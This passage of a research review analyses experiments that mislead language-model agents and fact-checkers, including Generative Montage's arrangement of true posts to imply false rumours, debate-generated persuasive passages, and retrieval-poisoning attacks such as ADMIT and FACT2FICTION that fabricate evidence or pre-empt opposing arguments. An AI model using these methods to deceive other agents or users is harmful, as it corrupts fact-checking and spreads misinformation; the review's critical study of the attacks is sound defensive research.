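A model that recognises a conflict may still not weigh it properly. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that contexts with both correct and conflicting evidence raised models' confidence about as much as correct evidence alone did. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are also not a reliable check. On 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right document 26% of the time.

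Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between the information models can report about a source and how much that information affects their choices. They presented opposite claims from two sources, one that had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and one that had been right in four of eight, which is no better than chance. In separate requests, they asked which source had the better record and which claim to accept. They then swapped the records and measured how much the model's choices changed.

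| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices when the records were exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

Qwen3.8-27B nearly always identified which source had the better record, but this had no effect on its decisions. GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time. Because no further evidence settles the dispute, Zhang and colleagues treat neither response as correct. But if the reports are otherwise equal, there is little reason to believe a source that is right half the time over one with a good record.

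The way facts about sources are presented can change how much they influence a model. When the researchers restated these facts after the original text, the effect of swapping the sources' records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Organising the same facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64.4 points. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, hardly responded to the records in any of these conditions. In models that do respond, an author may be able to give a source's record more influence by repeating it.

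### What a hostile author could exploit

None of these experiments included an attacker who adapted to the model's responses. The campaign test by Liu, Zhou and Wang comes closest, but its records followed fixed templates and its targets were small open models. The other tests measured general weaknesses that an attacker might use.

Repetition looks the most promising of these against smaller models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not have this weakness when the prompt disclosed how the reports depended on one another. An attacker would hide that dependence, so the agent would first have to discover that several posts describe the same trial. Shao and colleagues did not test whether models can do this, so their result does not show that frontier models would resist such a campaign.

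Overreaction also occurs in more capable models. Igoe and colleagues measured it in both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Overreaction would help an author who shows only a few striking results. But the measurements used structured biological data, and the models might respond differently to a news story or a product review.

Changing the order of the evidence gives an attacker little advantage against the most recent models in these tests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not favor evidence placed first, and GPT-6 Sol barely responded to text order. Older and smaller models are more vulnerable to reordering, but the most effective order differs between models, so an attacker would need to know which model will read the text or test several orders on that model.

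An unreliable source could still persuade models that recognise its poor record and give it little weight. In a test that supplied the source's record in the prompt, GPT-5.4 had this weakness but GPT-6 Sol did not. However, a newly created account would have no such record.

A model could avoid all of these errors and still accept a false target claim, because additive updating does not account for how an author selected the evidence. None of these experiments asked a model to estimate how much evidence an author had left out.

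## True fragments arranged to suggest a false conclusion

Generative Montage is an automated procedure that starts with a pool of true reports about an event and a claim that those reports do not establish. From the reports, it composes a short series of posts meant to make a reader model accept the claim. The experiments on weighing evidence mostly lacked an attacker of this kind. Hu and colleagues introduced Generative Montage in January 2026 and published an extended study in November that keeps the main experiment, rewrites the definitions and adds controls.

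Generative Montage takes its name from film editing. In the Kuleshov effect, viewers read different emotions into the same neutral face depending on which images surround it. Generative Montage applies this idea to a social media feed, leading the reader model to infer the attacker's claim from posts that do not state it.

### Local truth and global lie

In the January paper, Hu and colleagues define an attack by two conditions. "Local truth" applies to each fragment of evidence. A fragment *e* is locally true if it fully agrees with the actual state of events *G*:

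P(*e* | *G*) = 1.

"Global lie" applies to the evidence as a whole. A set of fragments *E* meets this condition if it produces a stronger belief in a fabricated hypothesis *F* than in the corresponding real one *R*:

P(*F* | *E*) > P(*R* | *E*).

The attacker looks for the ordered series of fragments that makes belief in *F* as strong as possible while every fragment stays locally true.

In Hu and colleagues' definition of a global lie, P is the probability that the agent assigns, rather than the one a careful reader should assign. The same feed is therefore a global lie for a model that accepts the false claim but not for one that rejects it. The definition leaves out whether the evidence justified the agent's belief. If a careful reader would also favour the false claim after seeing only the true fragments, a model that accepts it has reasoned well from a misleading sample. The definition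 also requires a known true hypothesis for comparison, which many rumours lack.

In November, Hu and colleagues separated the two issues. In symbols, an attack with evidence *E* and target claim *h* succeeds if

*E* ⊭ *h* and *a*(feed, *h*) = 1,

where ⊭ means "does not establish" and *a* is 1 when the model accepts the claim. This is clearer because whether the evidence establishes a claim no longer depends on how any model reacts to it. It also covers unresolved claims. Even if a rumour later turns out to be true, a model that accepted it on insufficient evidence made a mistake.

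However, "establish" is a strict standard. In the lozenge example, eight favourable trials out of eight would not strictly prove that the lozenge works, but the odds would be about 65,000 to 1, and a reader could reasonably accept that conclusion. Under the November definition, a model that accepted it would count as misled. The acceptance rates therefore include every accepted conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, even slightly.

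### How the procedure builds a feed

Three roles divide the work, all played by GPT-4.1-mini:

- The Writer selects reports from the pool and drafts an account that makes the target claim plausible without presenting it as an established fact.
- The Editor cuts the approved draft into short posts and puts them in order.
- The Director reviews the work of both. It compares statements with the source records, rejects unsupported additions, estimates how strongly the text suggests the target and returns criticism for the next revision.

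The Director stands in for the model that will read the feed, so the attacker does not need to query that model. Hu and colleagues gave the same feeds to every reader model.

The Writer drafts new posts rather than reusing the original tweets. In January, Hu and colleagues described it as using ambiguity and generalisation to bridge the gap between the facts and the target. A vague restatement of a true report can suggest more than the report did, even if a fact-checker would pass it. The Director had to catch such cases, but it also judged how persuasive the posts were.

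### From early presence to first victim

One false target claim is that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. The attackers had already killed journalists inside the building.

In its draft, the Writer placed Merabet outside the building, described a confrontation, and mentioned that the hashtag #JeSuisAhmed had spread and that reports confirmed his death. The Editor turned this into seven posts, ordered from the start of the attack to the officer's presence, the hashtag and the death. An agent that read the posts judged the target claim true with a stated confidence of 0.92, reasoning that the timeline suggested an early encounter. The agent accepted the claim in all five runs.

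The agent treated Merabet's place in the account as his place in the order of deaths, which the posts do not establish. His presence at the start makes an early death somewhat more likely, but the posts would read much the same if he had died later, so their likelihood ratio for an early death is not far above 1. The arrangement depends on omitting a report of the deaths inside the building, which would have settled the question. The published summary of the feed does not include one.

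Hu and colleagues call this failure "narrative overfitting", in which a model infers a connection between true fragments, then treats that connection as if the fragments had established it. In another of their examples, from the hostage siege at a Sydney café, the posts reported people visible inside and a count of 13. The agent assumed that everyone counted was a hostage and concluded that there were 13 hostages.

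In some of the other examples, the agent has less to infer. For the claim that the Ottawa shooting suspect was a convert to Islam, the draft mentions reports of a conversion. For the claim that journalists had orders to stay in Moscow because a major Kremlin announcement was pending, the draft includes a request that journalists remain and the expectation of a major statement. The agent rejected the Moscow claim. An agent that accepts a claim of this kind may simply be trusting a report, so not every acceptance is a case of narrative overfitting.

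The agent's first report could provide better evidence because the agent writes it before seeing the target. If the agent makes the target its central claim there, it must have drawn the connection without prompting. Hu and colleagues describe this happening in the Merabet example, but neither paper reports how often it happened overall. The acceptance rates come from the later question, which states the target.

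### Acceptance across 14 models

The experiment used CoPHEME, which Hu and colleagues adapted from PHEME, a dataset of Twitter conversations about news events. CoPHEME contains 1,090 rumour targets and 4,950 evidence items, and covers the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney siege, the Ferguson protests, the Ottawa shooting, the Germanwings crash and a period when Vladimir Putin disappeared from public view. Fourteen models judged the targets, with five runs per target.

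| Reader model | Overall acceptance | Lowest event | Highest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% | 68.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 85.5% | 70.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.1% | 66.7% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 79.2% | 66.0% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 56.4% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 76.8% | 36.7% | 88.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.7% | 61.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 20.0% | 80.6% |
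| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.9% | 53.9% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 71.6% | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 36.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 16.7% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.4% | 31.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 42.4% | 16.7% | 63.6% |

On average, the eight proprietary models accepted the target conclusions in 74.4% of runs, and the six open-weight models in 70.3%. The January paper reports 70.6% for the open-weight models, but its own rows average 70.3%. Feeds written by GPT-4.1-mini worked about as well on Claude and DeepSeek models as on other GPT models, so an attacker would not need to know which model will read the posts.

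Newer or larger models resisted better in two families. Acceptance fell from 91.5% to 76.7% to 42.4% over three generations of Claude Haiku, and from 85.5% to 65.9% between the smallest and largest GPT-4.1 models. But in the Qwen2.5 family, acceptance rose with size. Hu and colleagues argue that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible, partly because step-by-step prompts raised acceptance in two open-weight models. They acknowledge that the proprietary models show the opposite trend.

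The two papers also describe the final question differently. In the January paper, the agent is asked whether it believes the target claim, while in the November paper it is asked whether the feed supports the claim. An agent could know that a claim is false and still answer that the feed supports it, since the feed was composed to point that way. Some acceptances may therefore reflect the feed's slant rather than what the agent believes about the event.

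### How confident the agents were

Hu and colleagues also counted high-confidence acceptances, in which the agent stated a confidence of at least 0.8 in its first report and later accepted the target. These made up at least half of all runs in 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event. On Charlie Hebdo, GPT-4.1 accepted the target in 77.1% of runs, and did so with high confidence in 73.7%. High-confidence acceptances were less common for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which on Ferguson accepted the target in 32.0% of runs but did so with high confidence in only 8.0%.

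This confidence concerns the claim the agent itself inferred, so the high-confidence rates do not measure how sure agents were of the rumours. For Putin's disappearance, GPT-4.1 accepted only 16.7% of the targets, yet its average confidence was 0.90, evidently in something other than those targets. The rates do suggest that a reader of the agent's first report would often see no sign of doubt. Acceptance stayed above half when five agents voted or another model reviewed their reports.

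### Were the targets false and the fragments true?

CoPHEME's targets include rumours that journalists labelled false and rumours they labelled unverified. Neither paper gives the split, but it can be worked out from the original label counts, which *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) lists for each PHEME event. In all six events, the number of false and unverified conversation threads combined equals the number of CoPHEME targets. In total, 402 threads were labelled false and 688 unverified, so 63% of the targets were unverified. For Ferguson, only 8 of 274 were labelled false.

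The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that models accepted claims the evidence had not established, but not that they accepted false claims 74.4% of the time. In January, Hu and colleagues marked all six of their worked examples as contradicted by the ground truth. In the November paper, they were more careful and described the same claims only as rumours.

The matching counts also mean that the 1,090 targets correspond to Twitter threads, and several threads can be about the same claim. Kochkina and colleagues note that the smaller events in PHEME each centre on a single rumour story. One of these events, Putin's disappearance, supplies 126 targets.

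The models may have judged fewer targets than the headline number. Most acceptance rates for the Putin event are multiples of one-thirtieth, such as 16.7%, 20.0% and 63.3%. Six targets with five runs each would produce this pattern. The rates for the other events fit 35, 33, 40, 33 and 11 targets, which brings the total to 158. Hu and colleagues kept the same number of targets after removing duplicates for a later experiment. If this inference is right, each model's overall rate rests on about 790 runs rather than 5,450. The averages would still indicate widespread acceptance, but the rates for individual events would be much less precise.

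The fragments are also less certain to be true than the term "local truth" implies. The evidence pool combines rumours labelled true with tweets labelled "non-rumour", and the journalists assessed only the rumours for truth. By the counts in *All-in-one*, 3,942 of the 4,950 evidence items (80%) are non-rumours. The Ferguson pool has only 10 items labelled true, and the Putin pool has none. Most non-rumours may well be accurate, but the labels do not confirm it.

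The evidence may have established some of the targets. Hu and colleagues removed source items that stated the target outright, but they did not check by hand what the remaining items jointly proved. When GPT-4.1-mini later classified the posts for the Grounded Monitor defence, it labelled a post as establishing the target by itself in 6.3% of the rumour feeds. If those labels are right, accepting the target was justified in those cases.

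### Whether the models already knew the events

All six events took place in 2014 and 2015, before the developers trained any of these models. A model might accept a rumour because the rumour was in its training data, or reject it because the correction was. Every condition in the main experiment includes a feed, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the posts from what the models learned in training.

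In November, Hu and colleagues added this comparison for three small open models and 158 targets. They also replaced the names of people, places and organisations with invented ones. In one condition, they did this only in the finished posts. In another, they did it in the evidence, then used the procedure to compose new feeds.

| What the model read | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
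| Claim alone, real names | 5.8% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| Claim alone, invented names | 1.5% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| Feed with real names | 57.2% | 60.3% | 89.0% |
| Same feed with invented names | 57.2% | 59.1% | 87.8% |
| New feed composed from renamed evidence | 36.9% | 37.3% | 64.1% |

Memory explains little of the effect on these models. They rarely accepted the claims when they were shown no feed, and changing the names in a finished feed lowered acceptance by at most 1.2 percentage points.

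Composing new feeds from the renamed evidence made a much larger difference, lowering acceptance by 20 to 25 points. Restoring the real names in these feeds did not bring acceptance back up, so the difference must lie in the text that the procedure wrote. GPT-4.1-mini may have written more misleading posts about events it recognised. From the claim alone, it recognised the event for 44.5% of the real targets and 5.5% of the renamed ones. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and the two batches of generated text might differ for other reasons.

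The Director did not detect the difference. It gave the new feeds about the same score for their sequence of posts (8.66 versus 8.67 out of 10) and a higher score for the narrative (8.23 versus 7.87). An attacker who relied on these scores would have expected the new feeds to work at least as well.

This result matters for attacks about unfamiliar or breaking events, which the attacker's model has no memory of. The acceptance rates of 37% to 64% are still far above those for the claim alone, but well below the headline figures.

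### Newer models and a version with images

The newest models in the text experiment date from 2025, and there appears to be no independent replication on later ones. The closest test comes from the same research group and uses images. In *VisualMontage*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) selected frames from real videos, arranged them and captioned them accurately. In their opening example, a photograph of residents waiting and another of a rescue boat leaving suggest that rescuers abandoned the residents. The residents were evacuated between the two photographs.

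This experiment avoids several problems with the text version. It uses 544 targets from 61 videos, and each video's verified context contradicts its targets, so none of the claims is unresolved. It also compares the composed feed with the claim alone and with frames sampled from the whole video in their original order.

| Reader model | Claim alone | Frames in original order | Composed feed |
|---|---|---|---|
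| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.8% | 14.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.4% | 3.7% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.4% | 8.4% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.1% | 11.2% | 60.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 48.6% |

The composed feeds raised acceptance by 42 to 63 percentage points over ordinary samples from the same videos. Newer models are therefore vulnerable to this kind of selection, at least with images. Claude Haiku 5.5 audited the feeds, and 92.65% passed checks that each post was accurate and had little influence on its own. If only acceptances of feeds that passed are counted, the proprietary models' average acceptance rate falls from 61.9% to 56.9%.

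The results do not transfer directly to text. On 38 targets about aerospace operations, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted the claim in 72.1% of runs when it saw only the images, 63.7% when it saw the published mixture and 41.6% when it saw only the captions. Adding captions weakened the attack, perhaps because an accurate description limits what a reader can read into a picture. The captions were written to accompany images rather than to mislead on their own, so 41.6% is not a good estimate of how often a purpose-built text attack would succeed against a current model.

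### Which parts of the procedure matter

Hu and colleagues tested how much each role contributes by removing the roles in turn for the Charlie Hebdo targets. The full procedure achieved 77.0% acceptance. Acceptance was 69.7% without the Editor's sequencing, 63.5% without revisions guided by the Director, and 26.8% when a single prompt replaced the separate roles.

The division of labour may not account for the whole 50-point gap. On average, the Writer and the Editor each needed about three rounds before the Director first approved their output. With a review in every round, that is about a dozen model calls, compared with one for the single prompt. Hu and colleagues note that the prompts also differed. They did not test a single agent that revised its own work over the same number of calls.

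However, extra revision cannot explain the whole gap. Without the Director's feedback, the Writer and the Editor each produced one output, so two calls were enough to reach 63.5%. Most of the gain came between one call and two, which suggests that separating drafting from composing posts helped, although the wording of the prompts may also have contributed.

These figures probably describe a single reader model, because the full procedure's 77.0% acceptance and 64.9% high-confidence acceptance are identical to the results for DeepSeek-R1-14B on Charlie Hebdo. In the image version, where GPT-5.6 Luna read the aerospace feeds, the single agent came much closer to the full team, at 48.5% against 63.7%. The large advantage of using three roles may therefore be specific to DeepSeek-R1-14B on Charlie Hebdo.

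Neither version isolates the effect of order. Removing the text Editor also removes the step that optimises how the draft is split into posts, so the 7.3-point loss cannot be attributed to order alone. A cleaner test would show a model the same posts in shuffled order. Hu and colleagues describe such a test in the image study, but their random-order condition instead samples different frames from the whole video. Selection may therefore account for most of the effect, which would fit the small order effects found in recent models. We also don't know how much using separate accounts contributes, because neither study reports results for the same posts under one name.

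### Longer feeds

In January, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read feeds of different lengths about Charlie Hebdo. The model accepted the false conclusion more often as the number of posts increased, up to a peak at 11 to 15, and less often at 16 to 20. They suggest that short feeds give the model too little material to form a story, while long ones overload it, dilute the suggestion or introduce contradictions.

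The comparison does not test these explanations. The feeds differed in content as well as length, so the longer ones may have contained less suitable material. Researchers could separate the effects of length and content by adding neutral posts to one copy of a feed and posts that contradict the target to another, then comparing the results.

The image study found a similar peak in acceptance, at 72.5% for feeds with 15 items, compared with 64.9% for six. Acceptance fell to 56.3% at 20 items but rose to 62.0% at 30. However, the procedure completed only 22.5% of its attempts at 15 items, against 55.9% at six. Of all attempts, 9.9% at 15 items and 33.9% at six both passed the audit and were accepted by a majority of runs. Attackers may be limited more by the difficulty of composing a long feed from accurate material than by how the reader model responds to its length.

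## Stating the opposing case in order to defeat it

The posts about Ahmed Merabet misled their reader partly because none of them mentioned the deaths inside the building. An omission like this stops working once the agent finds the missing report. An attacker who expects the agent to search can instead mention the opposing evidence before the agent finds it and give a reason to discount it.

### What a rebuttal does to the evidence

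Suppose an agent has found all eight lozenge trials, which together put the probability that the lozenge works at about 6%. A text that describes only the favourable trials should not change that estimate, because the agent has already counted them.

A rebuttal can change the total. In two of the unfavourable trials, participants took half the recommended dose. If half a dose would probably fail whether or not the full dose works, those two trials are not evidence about the full dose. Their likelihood ratio rises from 1/4 to 1, so they add nothing to the total. Three trials remain on each side, at 6 decibans each, so the total is 18 − 18 = 0, or a probability of 50%.

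So far the agent has reasoned correctly. The attacker gains if the agent also discounts the other three unfavourable trials, which the text does not criticise. If the agent gives them half their proper weight, the total is 18 − 9 = 9 decibans, or 89%. If it ignores them, it reaches 98.5%.

Stating the opposing case can also make a message less persuasive. An agent that has only the manufacturer's text and trusts it reaches 98.5% if the text leaves out the unfavourable trials. If the text reports them along with the half-dose rebuttal, and the agent weighs everything properly, it reaches only 50%. Omission therefore works better for the attacker unless the agent will probably find the evidence anyway or distrust a text that lacks it. Mentioning the unfavourable trials without answering them reveals the same evidence without the benefit of a rebuttal.

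### Experiments on people

In 1991, the communication researcher Mike Allen combined earlier experiments on people and found a similar ranking. Two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages, and then by two-sided messages that only mentioned the opposing arguments. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, had found the same ranking in new experiments with 17 messages, so the ranking does not depend on one well-written text.

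A later meta-analysis by Daniel O'Keefe covered 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside consumer advertising, messages that refuted the opposing case were more persuasive and more credible than one-sided messages, while messages that mentioned it without refuting it were less persuasive and no more credible. In advertising, refutation made no significant difference to persuasiveness or credibility, although few studies had tested it.

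Outside advertising, admitting a weakness earned an author extra trust only if the author also answered it, which counts against the idea that people simply reward the admission. The advertising result suggests that a rebuttal would help the lozenge manufacturer more in an apparently independent review than in an advertisement, but this is uncertain because there are so few studies.

The effects are also small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Persuasive Message Design Choices*, reviewed evidence from 1,149 studies of 30 choices a writer can make, including whether to use a one-sided or two-sided message, and concluded that these choices make little difference to how persuasive a message is.

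In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew on Allen's and O'Keefe's meta-analyses to build a program that scores persuasive language on 15 features, including the treatment of opposing views. They compared the scores with people's responses to arguments in four datasets. They single out evidence, emotional language and logical connection as broadly linked to persuasion, but not the treatment of opposing views. The program relies largely on word lists, however, so it may miss many rebuttals.

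A weak argument can also backfire. In 2011, Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman reported that people who received one weak piece of evidence for an outcome judged it less likely than people who received none, even though other participants rated the same evidence as supportive. They attributed this to people focusing on the weak cause they were given and forgetting other possible causes of the same outcome.

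By the same logic, a text that gives one feeble reason to doubt the lozenge might make people more confident in it than a text that gives none. Under the odds arithmetic this should never happen, because even a weak opposing finding has a likelihood ratio below 1. The 2011 experiments concerned evidence for an outcome rather than token objections in a persuasive text, so applying them to two-sided messages is a guess. The effect could also hurt an attacker who adds weak supporting studies to a good case.

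### The missing experiment on language models

Nobody appears to have published the same controlled comparison for language models. It would require three versions of a message about one claim: one-sided, two-sided with a rebuttal, and two-sided without one. All three should draw on the same true findings and be about the same length, because a rebuttal usually adds words and new facts as well as answering the opposing evidence. Researchers would also need to test each version both when the model can get the opposing evidence from another source and when it can't, since a rebuttal should help most when the model would find that evidence anyway.

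Several published attacks use the opposing case to write or revise a misleading passage. But they also invent evidence, and most show the reader several texts or keep revising until a model gives the wrong verdict. Their success rates therefore do not measure the effect of the rebuttal alone, though some comparisons within the studies provide partial information about it.

### Writing a passage through a debate

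Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Debate to Deceive*, had two agents debate a claim, one arguing for the correct verdict and the other for the opposite one. The debate has four phases, which the researchers adapted from a format for debating competitions:

1. Each agent presents definitions and basic facts.
2. They exchange the standard arguments and counterarguments.
3. They add new points and try to rebut the other side's case.
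4. Each agent summarises its own case.

Both agents can see the earlier arguments, so the agent arguing the false side learns which objections it must answer. The attacker then gives that agent's closing summary to the fact-checking model. If the model still returns the correct verdict, the agent can revise the summary.

In the main test on Qwen3-32B, the fact-checking model saw only the claim and this passage, so it could learn of the arguments for the correct verdict only from the passage. Huang and colleagues do not report how many passages mention those arguments. The debate may produce a message that states and rebuts them, or a one-sided message that is better prepared.

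**Logic, emotion or credibility.** Before each turn, an agent chooses whether to argue mainly through logic, emotion or the credibility of its sources. It starts with equal probabilities for the three styles and updates them after each phase:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp( *η* × advantage ).

The advantage is a style's expected reward minus the average reward across styles, and *η* sets how fast the probabilities change. The reward combines a quality score from a judge model, a penalty for time and length, and an assumed payoff for using one style against another. Under these payoffs, emotion beats logic, credibility beats emotion and logic beats credibility, as in rock-paper-scissors. With the values Huang and colleagues chose, the balanced strategy is 40% logic, 40% emotion and 20% credibility.

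The choice of style mattered little. When the researchers fixed each agent's style for a whole debate, the styles differed by at most 2 percentage points against one another. In a separate test, choosing styles adaptively achieved 97.9% success, and choosing them at random with equal probabilities achieved 95.6%. A poor style might lose the attacker a few claims, but the high success rate must come mostly from something other than style.

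**Results.** The table shows how often the passage produced the attacker's verdict when the researchers applied no defence.

| Dataset | Subject | Qwen3-32B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | General facts | 98.5% | 84.0% |
| HealthVer | Health | 97.0% | 89.0% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | Climate | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| SciFact | Science | 100.0% | 94.0% |

Three other small models gave the attacker's verdict every time. Huang and colleagues estimate that Qwen3-32B would have given the attacker's verdict in 23.5% of trials without reading any passage. Excluding those trials, the attack's success rate on Qwen3-32B is about 99%.

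The passages clearly changed verdicts, but the models saw no competing evidence. A model that reads only one persuasive text has little reason to reject it unless it remembers the correct answer. The attack also doesn't check whether the facts or authorities in a passage are real, so invented evidence may account for much of the effect. All the fact-checking models were open-weight, with at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger models might resist better.

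Having an opponent seemed to help the writer. With up to ten attempts per claim, the two-agent procedure succeeded on 168 of 210 claims (80%), while a single agent succeeded on 38 (18%). But in the main test, Qwen3-32B gave the attacker's verdict more than 18% of the time with no passage to read. The single agent may have failed for reasons other than lacking an opponent, such as drifting towards the correct side. Qwen3-32B sometimes did this even in the debates, so the researchers added a check that each closing summary argued for the false verdict.

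The most direct evidence about rebuttals comes from removing one phase at a time. Success was 95% without the exchange of standard arguments and counterarguments, 85% without the phase for new points and rebuttals, 85% without the opening phase, and 90% without the summary. Each figure comes from only 20 FEVER claims, so the gap between 85% and 95% is two claims. A result of 85% (17 out of 20) is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 95%.

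### Revising a passage against contradicting evidence

A fact-checker that retrieves several documents will usually find some that contradict the attacker. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for this situation. The attacker cannot see the evidence the fact-checker will use, so the attack searches the web for passages that support the correct verdict. It gives these to a substitute fact-checker, along with a draft of the misleading passage. If the substitute still reaches the correct verdict, the attacker's model revises the draft and tries again. Wan and colleagues used a similar loop, in which models criticised and rewrote the evidence.

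On 100 FEVER claims, the first draft fooled the substitute 41% of the time, with no revision needed. Within five rounds, the procedure had produced a successful passage for 65% of the claims.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, when the real fact-checker read five passages, all supplied by the attacker, it gave the verdict the attacker wanted in 90% of cases on open-weight models, 84% on commercial models and 86% on reasoning models. When it read ten passages, half of them genuine, these rates fell to 80%, 65% and 67%, so the attack still succeeded in most cases.

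The sample passage uses an invented story to neutralise opposing evidence without disputing it. The claim is that Leonardo DiCaprio starred in *The Wolf of Wall Street*. The passage cites a fabricated Reuters report that another actor performed every scene and the studio digitally placed DiCaprio's face over his. Cast lists and reviews naming DiCaprio would look much the same if this were true, so the story brings their likelihood ratio close to 1, and a reader who accepts it has no reason to count them against it. But the story is very improbable, so the passage attributes it to Reuters to make it more believable.

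Wu and colleagues also tested prompt injection and three other attacks with the same number of passages. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates for those three other attacks and for ADMIT, averaged over the four datasets, with the fact-checker retrieving ten passages.

| Attack | How the passage handles opposing evidence | One passage | Five passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinfo-QA | Presents invented facts without revision against it | 19% | 46% |
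| PoisonedRAG | Presents invented facts tested without it | 27% | 57% |
| CorruptRAG | Dismisses it as outdated | 35% | 43% |
| ADMIT | Presents invented facts revised against it | 38% | 68% |

ADMIT succeeded more often than PoisonedRAG by about 11 points in both columns. Both attacks use invented evidence and inject the same number of passages, so fabrication and repetition alone do not explain the difference. Revision against opposing evidence is a plausible cause. But revision may also improve the writing in other ways, and ADMIT keeps a draft only once the draft has fooled a fact-checker or the attempts have run out.

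CorruptRAG's sample passage says that many outdated documents wrongly support the claim and that the latest data refute it, but it gives no data. With one passage, this attack still did almost as well on GPT-4o as ADMIT's detailed story, and the two tied at 48% on o1-mini. A model may therefore discount opposing evidence that a text describes as outdated, even if the text gives no reason.

Repeating the dismissal added little. On o1-mini, five CorruptRAG passages did slightly worse than one (46%), whereas five ADMIT passages raised success to 63%. This is probably because each invented story adds apparent evidence, while extra dismissals only repeat the same assertion, but the attacks differ in too many ways to be sure. Wu and colleagues classify CorruptRAG as a malicious instruction rather than misinformation, so part of its effect may come from the model obeying it.

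On some closed-ended claims, models gave the attacker's verdict, but their explanations included doubts about the quality of the evidence. A user who reads only the verdict would miss these doubts.

### Answering the fact-checker's own reasons

Some fact-checking agents split a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each, so a text that disputes the claim as a whole may answer none of the questions. He, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked two such agents, DEFAME and InFact, in *FACT2FICTION*.

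The attacker first submits the claim and reads the agent's verdict and justification. The attacker then predicts the questions the agent will ask and, for each one, plans a false answer that contradicts the justification. Finally, the attacker invents short pieces of evidence to support these answers, writing more for the questions on which the verdict seems to depend.

In one example, the claim is that a New Zealand food bill bans gardening. The fact-checker rejects it because the bill affirms people's right to grow food for their own use. An untargeted false answer would be that the bill restricts gardening. The targeted answer is that strict registration rules for sharing and trading food severely limit gardening, even for personal use. This lets the agent set aside its original reason, since a right can exist in law while other rules make it hard to use.

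He and colleagues also ran the attack with answers that were still false but ignored the justification. This is the closest published test of what answering the opposing case adds. The first column gives the number of attacker texts as a percentage of the available genuine texts, which averaged 823 per claim.

| Attacker's texts | DEFAME, targeted answers | DEFAME, untargeted answers | InFact, targeted answers | InFact, untargeted answers |
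|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 46.0% | 43.4% |
| 2% | 52.0% | 49.1% | 54.5% | 49.6% |
| 4% | 58.4% | 53.2% | 56.6% | 53.1% |
| 8% | 63.6% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 53.3% |

Targeted answers raised success by 1.5 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average of 3.9. Success rose in all eight comparisons, and in four more against a simpler fact-checker that does not split claims. Both versions used invented evidence, the same number of texts and the same writing model, so fabrication, repetition and fluency probably explain little of the gain.

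Other parts of the attack mattered more. Matching the texts to the agent's likely searches added 14.2 points against DEFAME when the attack used the most texts. Concentrating on the most important questions added 12.4 points against InFact when it used the fewest. An attacker may therefore gain more by getting the agent to retrieve the right document than by improving the document's argument.

The targeted answers contradict or work around the opposing reason but do not necessarily state it, so the experiment does not show whether openly admitting the opposing case helps. The amount of opposing evidence also varied. At the highest number of texts, 95.1% of what DEFAME retrieved came from the attacker, so there was little opposing evidence to rebut. In these tests, both fact-checkers and the attacker ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

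The passages from all three of these fact-checking attacks often evaded standard defences against suspicious text.

### Naming the correct answer and dismissing it

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied agents that analyse software vulnerabilities with the help of public write-ups. They wrote false write-ups and recorded whether an agent's plan depended on a false claim. They report that a write-up was more effective when it named the correct approach and then explained why it supposedly failed.

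This observation comes from pilot rounds, not a controlled comparison. Park and colleagues do not report success rates for write-ups that differ only in whether they include the dismissal. They also list other features that seemed to help, such as a first-person account, invented measurements and a complete alternative approach. Putting the correct answer first probably adds little, because order effects are small in most recent models.

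The main experiments do not fill this gap. In one, the researchers gave a false write-up directly to agents from three model families, with no correct write-up alongside it. For seven of the nine challenges, the write-up conceded that the real kind of weakness existed, then dismissed it or steered the agent towards a different one. For the other two, the write-up named the correct kind of weakness but gave false reasoning about it. The agents adopted the false claim in all 23 runs, so the experiment cannot show whether either approach works better.

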